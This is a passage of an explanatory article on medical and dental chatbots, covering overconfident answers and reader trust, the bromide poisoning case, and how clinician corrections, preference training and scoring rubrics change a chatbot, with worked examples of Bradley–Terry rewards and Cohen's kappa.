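| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

Two clinicians, who did not know which model had written each answer, were stricter on average than the four grading models. They judged 48% and 30% of a sample of 50 answers to be overconfident, while the grading models judged 16% to 34% overconfident. However, the deletions were crude and left 14 of the sample's 33 different messages still answerable, so a definite reply to those may have been sensible.

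### Whether readers notice

People tend to take coherence and politeness as signs of competence, according to *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's response to medical advice. They collected real questions and doctors' replies from an online health service, had a language model answer the same questions, and asked four physicians to rate the model's answers for accuracy. They then showed a selection to 300 members of the public.

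Participants correctly guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They rated the low-accuracy machine answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and were inclined to follow them. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so some were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The model is also several generations old. More accurate models will produce fewer such answers, but readers may be no better at spotting the ones that remain.

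Readers catch some errors. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations, five of which contained wrong advice. Between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that the wrong advice was accurate. The error that the most participants accepted was worded tentatively, telling someone with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration".

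Denecke and Gabarron conclude that participants heard the chatbot as confident whatever its tone, but participants rated its wrong answers as sounding less confident than its right ones. On a seven-point scale, the wrong answers averaged 3.9 to 4.3 and the right ones 4.8 to 5.8, and both groups included tentative and assertive answers. Perhaps people who disbelieve an answer also think it sounds less confident. The study can't settle this, because the researchers did not vary tone and accuracy independently, and they decided which advice was right without asking a clinician. There is little other evidence, as the systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three studies of how an AI system's expressed confidence affects trust.

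### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The published evidence is ambiguous about whether the best-known injury after a chatbot consultation was a case of confident misinformation, as is often claimed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride because it was detecting bromide, a chemically similar substance that is toxic in large amounts. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

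The man later explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. He consulted ChatGPT, where he read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", according to the case report. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Nobody has published what ChatGPT told the patient. The doctors did not have the conversation log and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide. It added that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later retelling, goes further than the doctors did by stating as fact that the chatbot suggested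 replacing chloride with bromide.

The chatbot may therefore have told him something true about chemistry, perhaps with a caveat, which he then applied to his diet. A single case also can't show how common such injuries are. Newer chatbots seem to handle the question better. Illingworth asked four of them in October 2026 (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*), and none repeated the mistake, although their answers left things out.

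### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to hedge. A hedge is useful if it appears only where there is real doubt and specifies what is uncertain. "Please consult a dentist" at the end of every answer does neither. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to almost 90% when the advice carried a disclaimer, and from about 41% to almost 90% when it did not. Warnings in the terms of service are even easier to miss. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson who was asked about the bromide case pointed to terms under which the company's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

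*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards describing the risks of chatbots, in an experiment with 500 people. The cards lowered trust, and cards about health lowered it further, but participants became no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not test whether they relied on it at the right times. A general loss of trust could lead someone to ignore correct advice to go to hospital.

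Showing a chatbot's uncertainty is not a simple fix either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A single uncertainty figure for the whole answer made people less sure of their own conclusions. Highlighting uncertain words made them agree with the chatbot more often, and uncertainty figures for each step of its reasoning led them to check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The figures came from an older model that was often overconfident, so better-calibrated figures might help more.

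Abstaining prevents errors but also withholds some good advice. If the calibrated chatbot that stated 90% for 60 answers and 40% for the other 40 declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, its errors would fall from 30 to 6, but it would also withhold 16 correct answers. If it sent all 40 of those people to a dentist, up to 16 might make a trip that a correct answer would have spared them. A needless appointment is a reasonable risk when the aim is to catch an infection that threatens the airway, but it is hard to justify for a question about mouthwash. Boie and colleagues accordingly say that no single threshold suits every use. For a chatbot that always states 90%, no threshold works, since any cut-off lets through either every answer or none.

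Citations let readers judge an answer by its evidence rather than its tone, provided they open the source and understand it. A parent holding a knocked-out tooth has no time to read a guideline, and clinicians don't always check sources. A citation can also make a false claim look credible if the cited passage doesn't support it.

Asking for missing facts is the remedy that best fits the bromide case, where "What do you want to use it for?" might have been enough. Similarly, if someone with toothache asks about ibuprofen, the chatbot needs to ask whether they take blood thinners or have kidney disease. Unlike a hedge, the patient's answer can change the advice. But patients may not know what their tablets do, and a long questionnaire will make some of them give up or guess. The chatbot also has to detect that a fact is missing, which many of the models in Afrasyab's experiment failed to do.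 And if someone is struggling to swallow, the chatbot has to tell them to call an ambulance before it asks any questions.

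## How practitioner feedback changes a chatbot

Clinicians can also reduce a chatbot's errors by correcting its answers. Suppose a dentist describes a patient whose back tooth aches long after a cold drink, with no swelling or fever, and the chatbot recommends amoxicillin. The dentist crosses this out and writes, "No antibiotic. Remove the pulp or extract the tooth." The developer can add that correction to the chatbot's instructions, documents or stored examples, or use it to train the model. The choice affects which other answers change and how easily the developer can undo the correction if the dentist was wrong.

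Ideally, the correction would change the advice for everyone with the same condition but not for a patient whose face is swelling, who may well need an antibiotic.

### Instructions, documents and stored examples

Most chatbots send the model a standing set of instructions with every question. The developer could add the line "Do not recommend antibiotics for toothache without swelling or fever." This would not change the model's parameters, but the model would receive the line with every question, even those about braces. Deleting the line would remove its effect from the next answer onwards. The wording matters, because if the developer left out "without swelling or fever", the chatbot might advise against antibiotics for a patient with a swollen face.

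In *Leveraging Large Language Models in the delivery of post-operative dental care*, Batool, Naved and colleagues (2024) instructed a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 to answer in no more than 50 words and to avoid medical problems outside dentistry. Those rules suit most questions after dental treatment, but they make it hard for the chatbot to help someone who takes blood thinners and is bleeding after an extraction.

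If the chatbot uses retrieval, the developer can instead correct the guideline passage that led it to recommend amoxicillin. The correction affects only questions that retrieve that passage, and the developer can undo it by restoring the old file. However, a dentist who words the same case differently could retrieve another passage that still recommends the drug.

Batool and colleagues also gave their chatbot a file of post-operative instructions collected from the internet. They compared it with ChatGPT, which had the same standing instructions but no file, and 36 dental specialists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The chatbot with the file received a higher share of acceptable ratings for crowns and dentures (92.5% against 77.5%) but a lower share for oral surgery (35% against 52.5%). The researchers suggest that the models' training data contained too little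 about oral surgery, but that does not explain why the chatbot with the file did worse than the one without it. Perhaps the file covered surgery badly. The two chatbots also used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different randomness settings, so the study can't isolate the effect of the file.

A model may not use a correction even when it is in the model's context. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested systems that process documents in advance and reuse the stored result. Unless developers rebuilt the stored result, the systems repeated outdated facts on most test items, even with the correction in the context. Wording an update so that it named the question it answered made the systems much more likely to adopt it, but they adopted false updates almost as readily.

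A stored example is the dentist's case saved with the corrected answer. When a similar question arrives, the program retrieves the example and gives it to the model as a pattern to follow. *Route, Retrieve, Reflect, Repair* (2026) describes a memory of this kind for medical images that improves later answers without changing any parameters. Which answers an example affects depends on what the search counts as similar. Two descriptions of toothache may differ only in the word "swelling", so the search could supply the wrong example for the patient who needs different treatment. Deleting an example removes its effect on future answers.

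### Training on the corrected answer

In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the dentist's answer more probable. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability. If the model gives the token "No" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. Raising the probability to 80% cuts the loss to 0.22.

Training a chatbot on practitioner feedback changes parameters that also produce its other answers, so nobody can list in advance which answers will change. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gives a possible example of training that damaged an ability it wasn't meant to change. Researchers asked Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of an open model, to rewrite patients' accounts before answering questions about them, and only 23% of its answers were in a usable form. Its medical fine-tuning appears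 to have removed its ability to follow such instructions. Another medical model, medgemma-4b-it, did not have this problem.

Fine-tuning on one set of questions can also fail to improve a model's answers to others. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 9,000 answers to 3,000 health questions. GPT-5.1 had written the answers using doctors' scoring criteria and ideal replies. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no sustained improvement.

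To undo a bad correction, a developer has to restore a copy of the model saved before training or, with LoRA, remove the added parameters, because they can't find and delete a single correction among the parameters. Either step also discards every other correction from the same training run, so the developer then has to train the model again without the bad one.

It makes sense to filter practitioners' corrections before training a chatbot on them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient visits for which an AI scribe had drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one ungrounded edit, a change based on information the model never had. If a dentist adds "the tooth is cracked" after looking at an X-ray that the chatbot didn't receive, training on the edited answer could teach the model to invent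 cracks.

Jeong and colleagues' method splits an edited document into atomic edits, each the smallest change that has a single reason. It reverses edits that the notes don't support or that reflect one clinician's style, then trains on the rest. For example, it would keep "no antibiotic" if the notes recorded no swelling or fever, but reverse a change made only because a clinician prefers bullet points. On simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, filtering kept much of the benefit of training while largely avoiding the unsupported statements that unfiltered edits introduced.

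### Training on preferences

The dentist may not write a correction at all, but simply choose between two answers. Say answer A recommends treating the pulp and answer B recommends amoxicillin. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers by assuming that each answer has a reward, r, and that the difference between the rewards determines how likely people are to prefer one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

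The function σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the chance that a dentist prefers A is 73%. With rewards of 3 and 0 it is 95%, and with equal rewards it is 50%. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. A high reward therefore doesn't mean that an answer is safe. If both answers wrongly recommended an antibiotic, the dentist could still pick the one with the better dose, and the data would not show that both were wrong.

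A reward model is a language model adapted to produce a single number for a question and answer. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the dentist's choice. If the dentist chose A, but the reward model starts by giving A 0 and B 1, that probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Swapping the two rewards raises the probability to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31. After training on many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no dentist has seen.

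The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually maximises the reward minus β × ln(answer's new probability ÷ its original probability) (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025). The second term penalises the chatbot for drifting from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

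Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does not use a separate reward model. It treats β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability) as the answer's reward and puts that into the Bradley–Terry formula. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the rewards differ by ln 2 − ln ½, or 1.39. The formula then gives an 80% chance that the dentist prefers A. But halving the probability of A and cutting that of B to an eighth of its original value gives the same 80%, even though the dentist's preferred answer has become less likely and the lost probability has gone to answers the dentist never saw.

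Preference training changes the chatbot's parameters, so its effects can spread as unpredictably as those of fine-tuning and are just as hard to undo. If the developer used a reward model, undoing them means retraining that model without the bad comparisons and then retraining the chatbot.

Preference training is also a weak way to teach clinical facts. Lambert describes it as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. *MedLLM* (2026) found that direct preference optimization (DPO) sharply widened the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers but barely changed accuracy. The model was very small, with about 0.1 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

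Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, fine-tuned a model on infertility treatment records, then tried three additions to it: clinical guidance in the prompt, DPO, and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the results matched the decisions doctors recorded.

| Version | Treatment method matched | Initial diagnosis at least partly matched |
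|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 73.8% | 87.5% |
| With guidance in the prompt | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| With DPO | 75.0% | 41.3% |
| With reinforcement learning | 76.5% | 89.4% |

DPO slightly improved the choice of treatment but halved the match on diagnosis. In a blind comparison of 100 cases, doctors then chose the fine-tuned version 51.2% of the time, the reinforcement-learning version 26.2% and the original treatment plan 22.7%. The percentages in the table measure agreement with the original plans, which these doctors chose least often, so a higher match does not necessarily mean better advice.

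### Scoring rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a number of points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the form used in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, where points can be positive or negative and a grader marks each criterion as met or not. An invented rubric for the dentist's case might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
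|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics will not relieve the pain | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends removing the pulp or the tooth | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of a spreading infection | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends an antibiotic anyway | −6 | Not met | Met |

*CLR-voyance* (2026) turns such marks into a training reward by dividing the points earned by the positive points available and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Answer A earns 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and answer B earns (4 + 3 − 6) ÷ 12, or 8%. A preference would record only that A was better, while the rubric also shows what was wrong with B and what A left out. A grader can also use the rubric to score a new answer without comparing it to another.

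In training, the chatbot writes several answers to a question, a second language model grades each against the rubric, and reinforcement learning makes the above-average answers more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did this with about 20,000 medical prompts, using rubrics written by GPT-4o. According to *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), partial credit, such as for meeting 17 of 18 criteria, helps keep training stable. The method depends on accurate grading, but *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that graders sometimes give high marks for content missing from the answer.

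A met-or-not rubric also gives zero to both an omission and a false statement. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each criterion +1 if the answer handles it correctly, 0 if it is missing and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. This raised a small model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 32.7 to 36.4.

A rubric covers only the faults its writer thought to list, whereas someone choosing between two answers can react to anything in them. Zhu and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, a language model compares them in pairs, and a preference counts only if it holds when their order is swapped. This brought the score to 39.0. Each version was trained only once, and language models wrote the rubrics, so the result is better evidence for the scoring method than for the use of experts.

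*RubricBench* (2026) found a substantial gap between rubrics written by people and those written by models. In one example, the human rubric required the answer to state that the task was not feasible. The model's rubric was a checklist of technical features and led to the opposite verdict.

Lyu and colleagues measured how physicians' revisions to rubrics affect a model trained on them. For each of 7,034 pairs of answers to health questions, three physicians chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric based on the majority choice. One physician then suggested revisions and another checked them, repeating this until they agreed. On the hardest HealthBench questions, a small model scored 5.2% before training, 21.2% after training on the drafts and 22.9% after training on the revised rubrics. The revisions helped more on HealthBench as a whole, raising the score from 46.9% with the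 drafts to 51.0%. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, however, the model scored higher with the drafts (85.3%) than with the revised rubrics (81.7%).

The work took 111 physicians 632 hours, or just over five minutes per question, and cost about $15,000. That is very little time to check a list of up to 20 criteria, and slower review might have added more.

To apply the physicians' rubrics to more questions, the team condensed them into 119 principles, grouped by features such as urgency and whether the question needs an in-person examination. Rubrics generated from these principles worked about as well as the physicians' own on the hardest HealthBench questions, scoring 24.4%. Each principle applies to a whole category of questions, so one correction can influence cases that share no wording with the original. Developers can also supply the principles when the chatbot answers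 instead of training it on them, which lets them withdraw a bad principle immediately without retraining.

### An orthodontic chatbot refined by two experts

*Evaluation of the impact of AI-based chatbot on orthodontic patient education* (Santonocito, Cicciù and Ronsivalle, 2025) describes a chatbot for people with braces or aligners, which was later tested in a randomised trial. Two orthodontic experts built it with Botpress, a free chatbot-building program. They started with common questions on the American Association of Orthodontists' website and based the answers on professional and government guidelines. During development they checked the answers against trusted sources and adjusted them in response to users' interactions and expert feedback.

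The paper does not report how many corrections the experts made, what they corrected or whether accuracy improved, but it describes the answers as predetermined and sorted under four menu options. A correction to such a chatbot probably changes one written answer, which makes its effect easy to predict and reverse. But fixed answers also prevent the chatbot from adapting its advice to an unusual case, a limitation that Santonocito and colleagues acknowledge.

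### What 107 comments changed

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account of feedback in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Their system, Hyperscribe, works inside electronic health records, where it listens to a consultation and drafts updates to the patient's chart, including diagnoses and prescriptions. It therefore records and organises decisions more than it advises on them. Clinicians left 107 comments while using it between September and December 2025.

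The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that Hyperscribe failed to produce a proper chart entry, for example by reducing a treatment plan to one sentence. Eight comments were about statements attributed to the wrong person. In one case, Hyperscribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The developers rewrote the instruction to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and also changed the speech-recognition service. Only two comments about misattribution followed, but it is impossible to tell which change helped.

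Other comments led to new code or a redesigned screen. Clinicians disagreed about how detailed notes should be, so the developers let them write their own instructions, which kept one doctor's preferences from affecting everyone else's notes. Some comments led to no change because the user had misunderstood the software. In the paper's table, seven of the 19 investigation outcomes were user education and six were improvements.

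Before releasing a change, the developers ran the new version on 823 test cases, and a language model scored the results against rubrics written by 20 clinicians. The first four versions, which differed in their instructions and structure, had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%. The score rose to 94.7% only when the developers switched to newer underlying models.

Over the same three months, error reports fell from 78.6% of comments to 30.0%. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, present this as evidence that the feedback process works. The specific fixes may well have helped, especially with the on-screen controls, which the test cases did not cover. But the newer models could account for some of the drop, and 107 comments are too few to separate the causes.

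### Testing a correction before keeping it

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns experts' corrections into rules and tests them. The system answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer drug trials. Some questions need a value that the table does not contain, such as a drug's class when only its name is listed. When an expert corrects such values, a language model writes a short program that reproduces the corrections.

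If there are at least six different values, the system withholds 30% of them while the model writes the program. The system accepts the program only if it gives the right result for at least 90% of the values used to write it and at least 90% of those withheld. With ten corrections, for instance, the model would be given seven, and the program would have to get the other three right. Look-up rules, such as a list matching drugs to classes, are exempt because no program could work out an unseen entry. For these, the system requires 95% agreement with all the corrections. It also stores approved database queries as examples for later questions.

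The researchers supplied corrections for 299 questions and tested the system on 1,201 others. It learned 24 programs, and its F1 score on the new questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. To check that it had not just memorised answers, they repeated the experiment using corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half still rose, from 84.1% to 90.5%. However, the corrections came from the reference answers and no clinician used the system, so the experiment tested only feedback that was always right.

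Even then, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% on 17 questions about a type of drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels, because the system reused a rule it had learned for a related type of question. Testing a rule on withheld values can show that it works for the questions it came from, but not that the system will apply it only to those questions. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule. In this system, the expert can at least read the faulty program and delete it without losing the other 23.

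## Why practitioners' feedback disagrees

A dentist's corrections, unlike those in Roy Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, come from judgement, and another dentist might not make them. If a developer shows five dentists an answer that recommends amoxicillin for a toothache, three may reject it and two may approve it. Before using those votes, the developer needs to know whether some dentists made careless mistakes, share a bad habit, or have good reasons to differ.

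### Noise, shared bias and reasonable disagreement

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divided it into parts. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues looked for those parts in 14 studies of doctors for their 2025 paper, *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*.

Level noise is variation in how strict reviewers are on average. If one dentist approves 95% of a set of answers and another approves 70% of the same set, they differ in level. Pattern noise is variation in how reviewers respond to particular cases, so two dentists who are equally strict overall can still disagree about which answers to approve. Dlugos and colleagues give the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and has since sent every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray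 of the heart's arteries.

Occasion noise arises when the same person judges the same case differently at another time, perhaps because they are tired or the clinic is running late. Kahneman and his co-authors count it as part of pattern noise. Occasion noise can be large. In one study that Dlugos and colleagues reviewed, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases more than once, and for 12 of the cases at least a fifth of the opinions changed.

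Shared bias is an error that many practitioners make in the same direction. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper on radiotherapy, gives the average squared error as bias² + noise². Suppose dentists score the safety of an answer from 0 to 10, and their scores average 1 point too high (the bias) with a standard deviation of 2 (the noise). The average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging four independent scores divides the squared noise by four, so the squared error falls to 1 + 1 = 2. With 100 dentists it is 1.04, and adding more cannot bring it below 1.

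A developer can find level noise by comparing reviewers' approval rates on the same answers, and occasion noise by having reviewers rate some answers again a few weeks later without telling them. Most of the remaining noise is stable pattern noise. But comparing reviewers with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. Finding one requires an outside standard, such as a guideline based on trials or a record of what happened to the patient.

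Practitioners sometimes disagree because more than one treatment is reasonable. An inflamed tooth can often be treated by root canal or by extraction, and the better choice may depend on the cost, the number of visits and how much the patient wants to keep the tooth. *Dentists' decisions regarding the need for cuspal coverage*, a study of how dentists restore back teeth, notes that differences between dentists may reflect real uncertainty about which treatment is best. Developers can keep such differences from adding noise to the feedback by telling reviewers what the patient wants and asking whether an answer is acceptable, rather than whether they would have done the same.

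A patient's preference between two sound treatments is different from a demand for one that doesn't work. Al-Khatib and AlMohammad (2022), in *Dentists' Habits of Antibiotic Prescribing May be Influenced by Patient Requests*, surveyed 345 dentists in Jordan. About a third reported that patients pressed them for unnecessary antibiotics more than once a week, and 15.7% reported prescribing them that often.

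### Why 84% agreement can mean very little

Two reviewers who approve almost everything will usually agree, even if they pick the answers to reject at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement observed minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that the difference could have been:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those above 0.80 almost perfect.

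Suppose two dentists review 100 chatbot answers and each approves 90.

| | Dentist B approves | Dentist B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist A approves | 82 | 8 |
| Dentist A rejects | 8 | 2 |

Dentists A and B agree on 84 of the 100 answers. By chance alone, they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. This low value points to a real problem, because dentist B rejected only two of the ten answers that dentist A rejected. If each dentist had approved half of the answers, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

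*Inter-examiner reliability in periodontal diagnosis and treatment planning using the 2018 classification* (Gundogdu, Balta-Uysal and Guzeldemir-Akcakanat, 2026) compared an experienced gum specialist with a first-year trainee in a Turkish dental hospital. The two independently assessed the records of 148 patients with gum disease. In 84.5% of patients, they agreed on whether teeth had drifted out of position, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.116.

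Kappa can also understate agreement when a finding is rare. Before the main study, the trainee judged ten patients twice for drifting teeth and gave the same answer for nine of them, yet kappa was zero. Reporting only kappa or only percentage agreement can therefore mislead readers, so it helps to see the counts as well.

### How far dentists differ

The specialist and the trainee worked from the same records, gum disease classification and European treatment guideline. They agreed completely on cleaning above the gum line and on follow-up care, but less well on treatments that require more judgement.

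| Treatment | Agreement | Kappa | Only the trainee recommended it | Only the specialist recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery to reduce gum pockets | 77.0% | 0.55 | 32 patients | 2 patients |
| Surgery to regrow lost tissue | 83.8% | 0.60 | 16 | 8 |
| Antibiotics taken by mouth or injection | 89.2% | 0.52 | 11 | 5 |

Nearly all the disagreement over pocket surgery was about patients whom only the trainee would have operated on. This is consistent with level noise, as the trainee had a lower threshold for operating. For the other two treatments, there were also a fair number of patients whom only the specialist would have treated, so pattern or occasion noise must have contributed. Gundogdu and colleagues suggest that inexperience made the trainee quicker to intervene. That is plausible, but the study had only one person at each level of experience, so it can't separate the effect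 of experience from that of temperament.

Dentists also disagree about what they see. In *The Detection of Dental Pathologies on Periapical Radiographs* (Meusburger, Wülk and colleagues, 2023), 14 dentists read 150 X-rays twice, at least four weeks apart, after a two-day training course. For tooth decay, the average kappa between dentists was 0.70 in the first round and 0.66 in the second, not far below the 0.78 between each dentist's own two readings. Much of the disagreement about decay could therefore come from individual dentists judging the same X-ray differently on different occasions. For bone loss around the teeth, kappa was 0.74 between each dentist's own readings but only 0.45 and 0.48 between dentists, so the dentists must have differed from one another in more lasting ways. Eleven of the 14 had under two years' experience, and a more experienced group might agree better.

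Clinicians can agree on a reading of an X-ray and still be wrong. In *Eligibility of a novel BW + technology*, Becker, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024) asked ten clinicians to look for decay in images of 96 human teeth, some of them transplanted, in the jaws of cadavers, then checked the teeth with a much more detailed scan. The clinicians marked 89% of the sites as sound, when only 63% were. They missed about 70% of the decay, mostly early damage in the enamel. The images probably caused much of this, but the effect on feedback would be the same as that of a shared habit. Several dentists could agree from an X-ray that a tooth was healthy and "correct" a chatbot that had rightly suspected decay.

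Differences in diagnosis lead to differences in treatment. In *Evaluation of the effectiveness of teledentistry on diagnostic accuracy and treatment planning*, 101 dentists in Jordan assessed the same cases. For an abscess, 50.5% would have extracted the tooth and 32.7% would have treated the pulp. For a knocked-out tooth, the correct answer in the study's key was not to replant it, but 12.9% would have done so, which trauma guidelines warn against for baby teeth.

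Money may explain part of the variation. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended treating him. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, he had one superficial cavity, for which Swiss guidelines recommend brushing and another check in a year. The 2017 working paper on the experiment found more overtreatment among dentists with shorter waits for an appointment. A dentist with empty slots may not have the same motive to overtreat when paid to review a chatbot's answers, but could still apply a threshold for treatment learned in practice.

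Reviewers agree much more when a question has a settled answer. In *Evaluation of Chatbot Responses to Text-Based Multiple-Choice Questions*, Chau, Thu and colleagues (2025) trained two dental specialists to apply the same standard, then had them grade chatbots' reasoning on licensing-exam questions. They agreed with a kappa of 0.83. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers using a reference answer but without joint training, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.61. A test built from exam questions will therefore make practitioner feedback look more consistent than it would be for real treatment decisions.

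### Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench

The largest analysis of disagreement about chatbot answers comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgements from OpenAI's test of health conversations, in each of which one of 186 physicians decided whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion.

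Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance of these met-or-not labels. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of it and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The 2.4% corresponds to level noise, so few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

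The 81.8% attributed to pattern and occasion noise is too high. The statistical model had no term for the individual case, so this remainder also includes real differences between answers, such as whether they tell a patient to call an ambulance.

Their own figures allow a rough correction. Two yes-or-no votes on the same case have a variance of ½ if they differ and 0 if they match, so disagreement on about 22% of cases gives an average variance of 0.11 within cases. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement between physicians accounts for about 60% of it. Real differences between answers judged on the same criterion account for a little under a quarter. Noise is still the largest part, and hardly any of it is level noise. The share of occasion noise is unknown because no physician judged the same case twice.

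Missing information made disagreement more likely. For some of the conversations, physicians in a separate exercise had agreed on what, if anything, was uncertain. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. Where the conversation lacked facts or was ambiguous, they disagreed on 28.0%, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

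Genuine medical ambiguity made no difference to how much they disagreed, perhaps because physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree that an answer should include that uncertainty. When a fact is missing, however, each may imagine a different patient. If a description of toothache doesn't mention swelling, one dentist may assume there is none and reject the antibiotic, while another imagines an infected jaw and approves it.

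Adding the missing facts before asking for feedback is therefore sensible and takes little effort, but no one has yet shown that it reduces disagreement. It would probably leave most disputes unresolved, since uncertainty from missing facts explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Conversations with missing facts may also have been graded on more contentious criteria. Criteria about whether the chatbot should seek more context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%.

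### Antibiotics for toothache

Antibiotics for toothache are a good test of shared bias because there is an outside standard. The American Dental Association's *Evidence-based clinical practice guideline on antibiotic use for the urgent management* (2019) recommends against antibiotics for most toothache in adults with healthy immune systems, even if they can't get dental treatment at once, because the benefits are probably negligible and the harms potentially large. It reserves antibiotics for patients who have signs such as fever or malaise, or a high risk of developing them.

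Many dentists prescribe antibiotics for an inflamed pulp despite advice against it. In *Over-Prescription of Antibiotics for Pulpitis*, Delgado-Giugni, León-López and colleagues (2025) combined 12 surveys of 3,189 dentists and estimated that 19.2% do so. The estimate was 26.9% for general dentists and 5.1% for endodontists, who specialise in root canal treatment. Individual surveys ranged from about 1% to more than half, and Delgado-Giugni and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. The surveys relied on dentists' own accounts, and some dentists may have been reluctant to admit to a practice they knew was discouraged.

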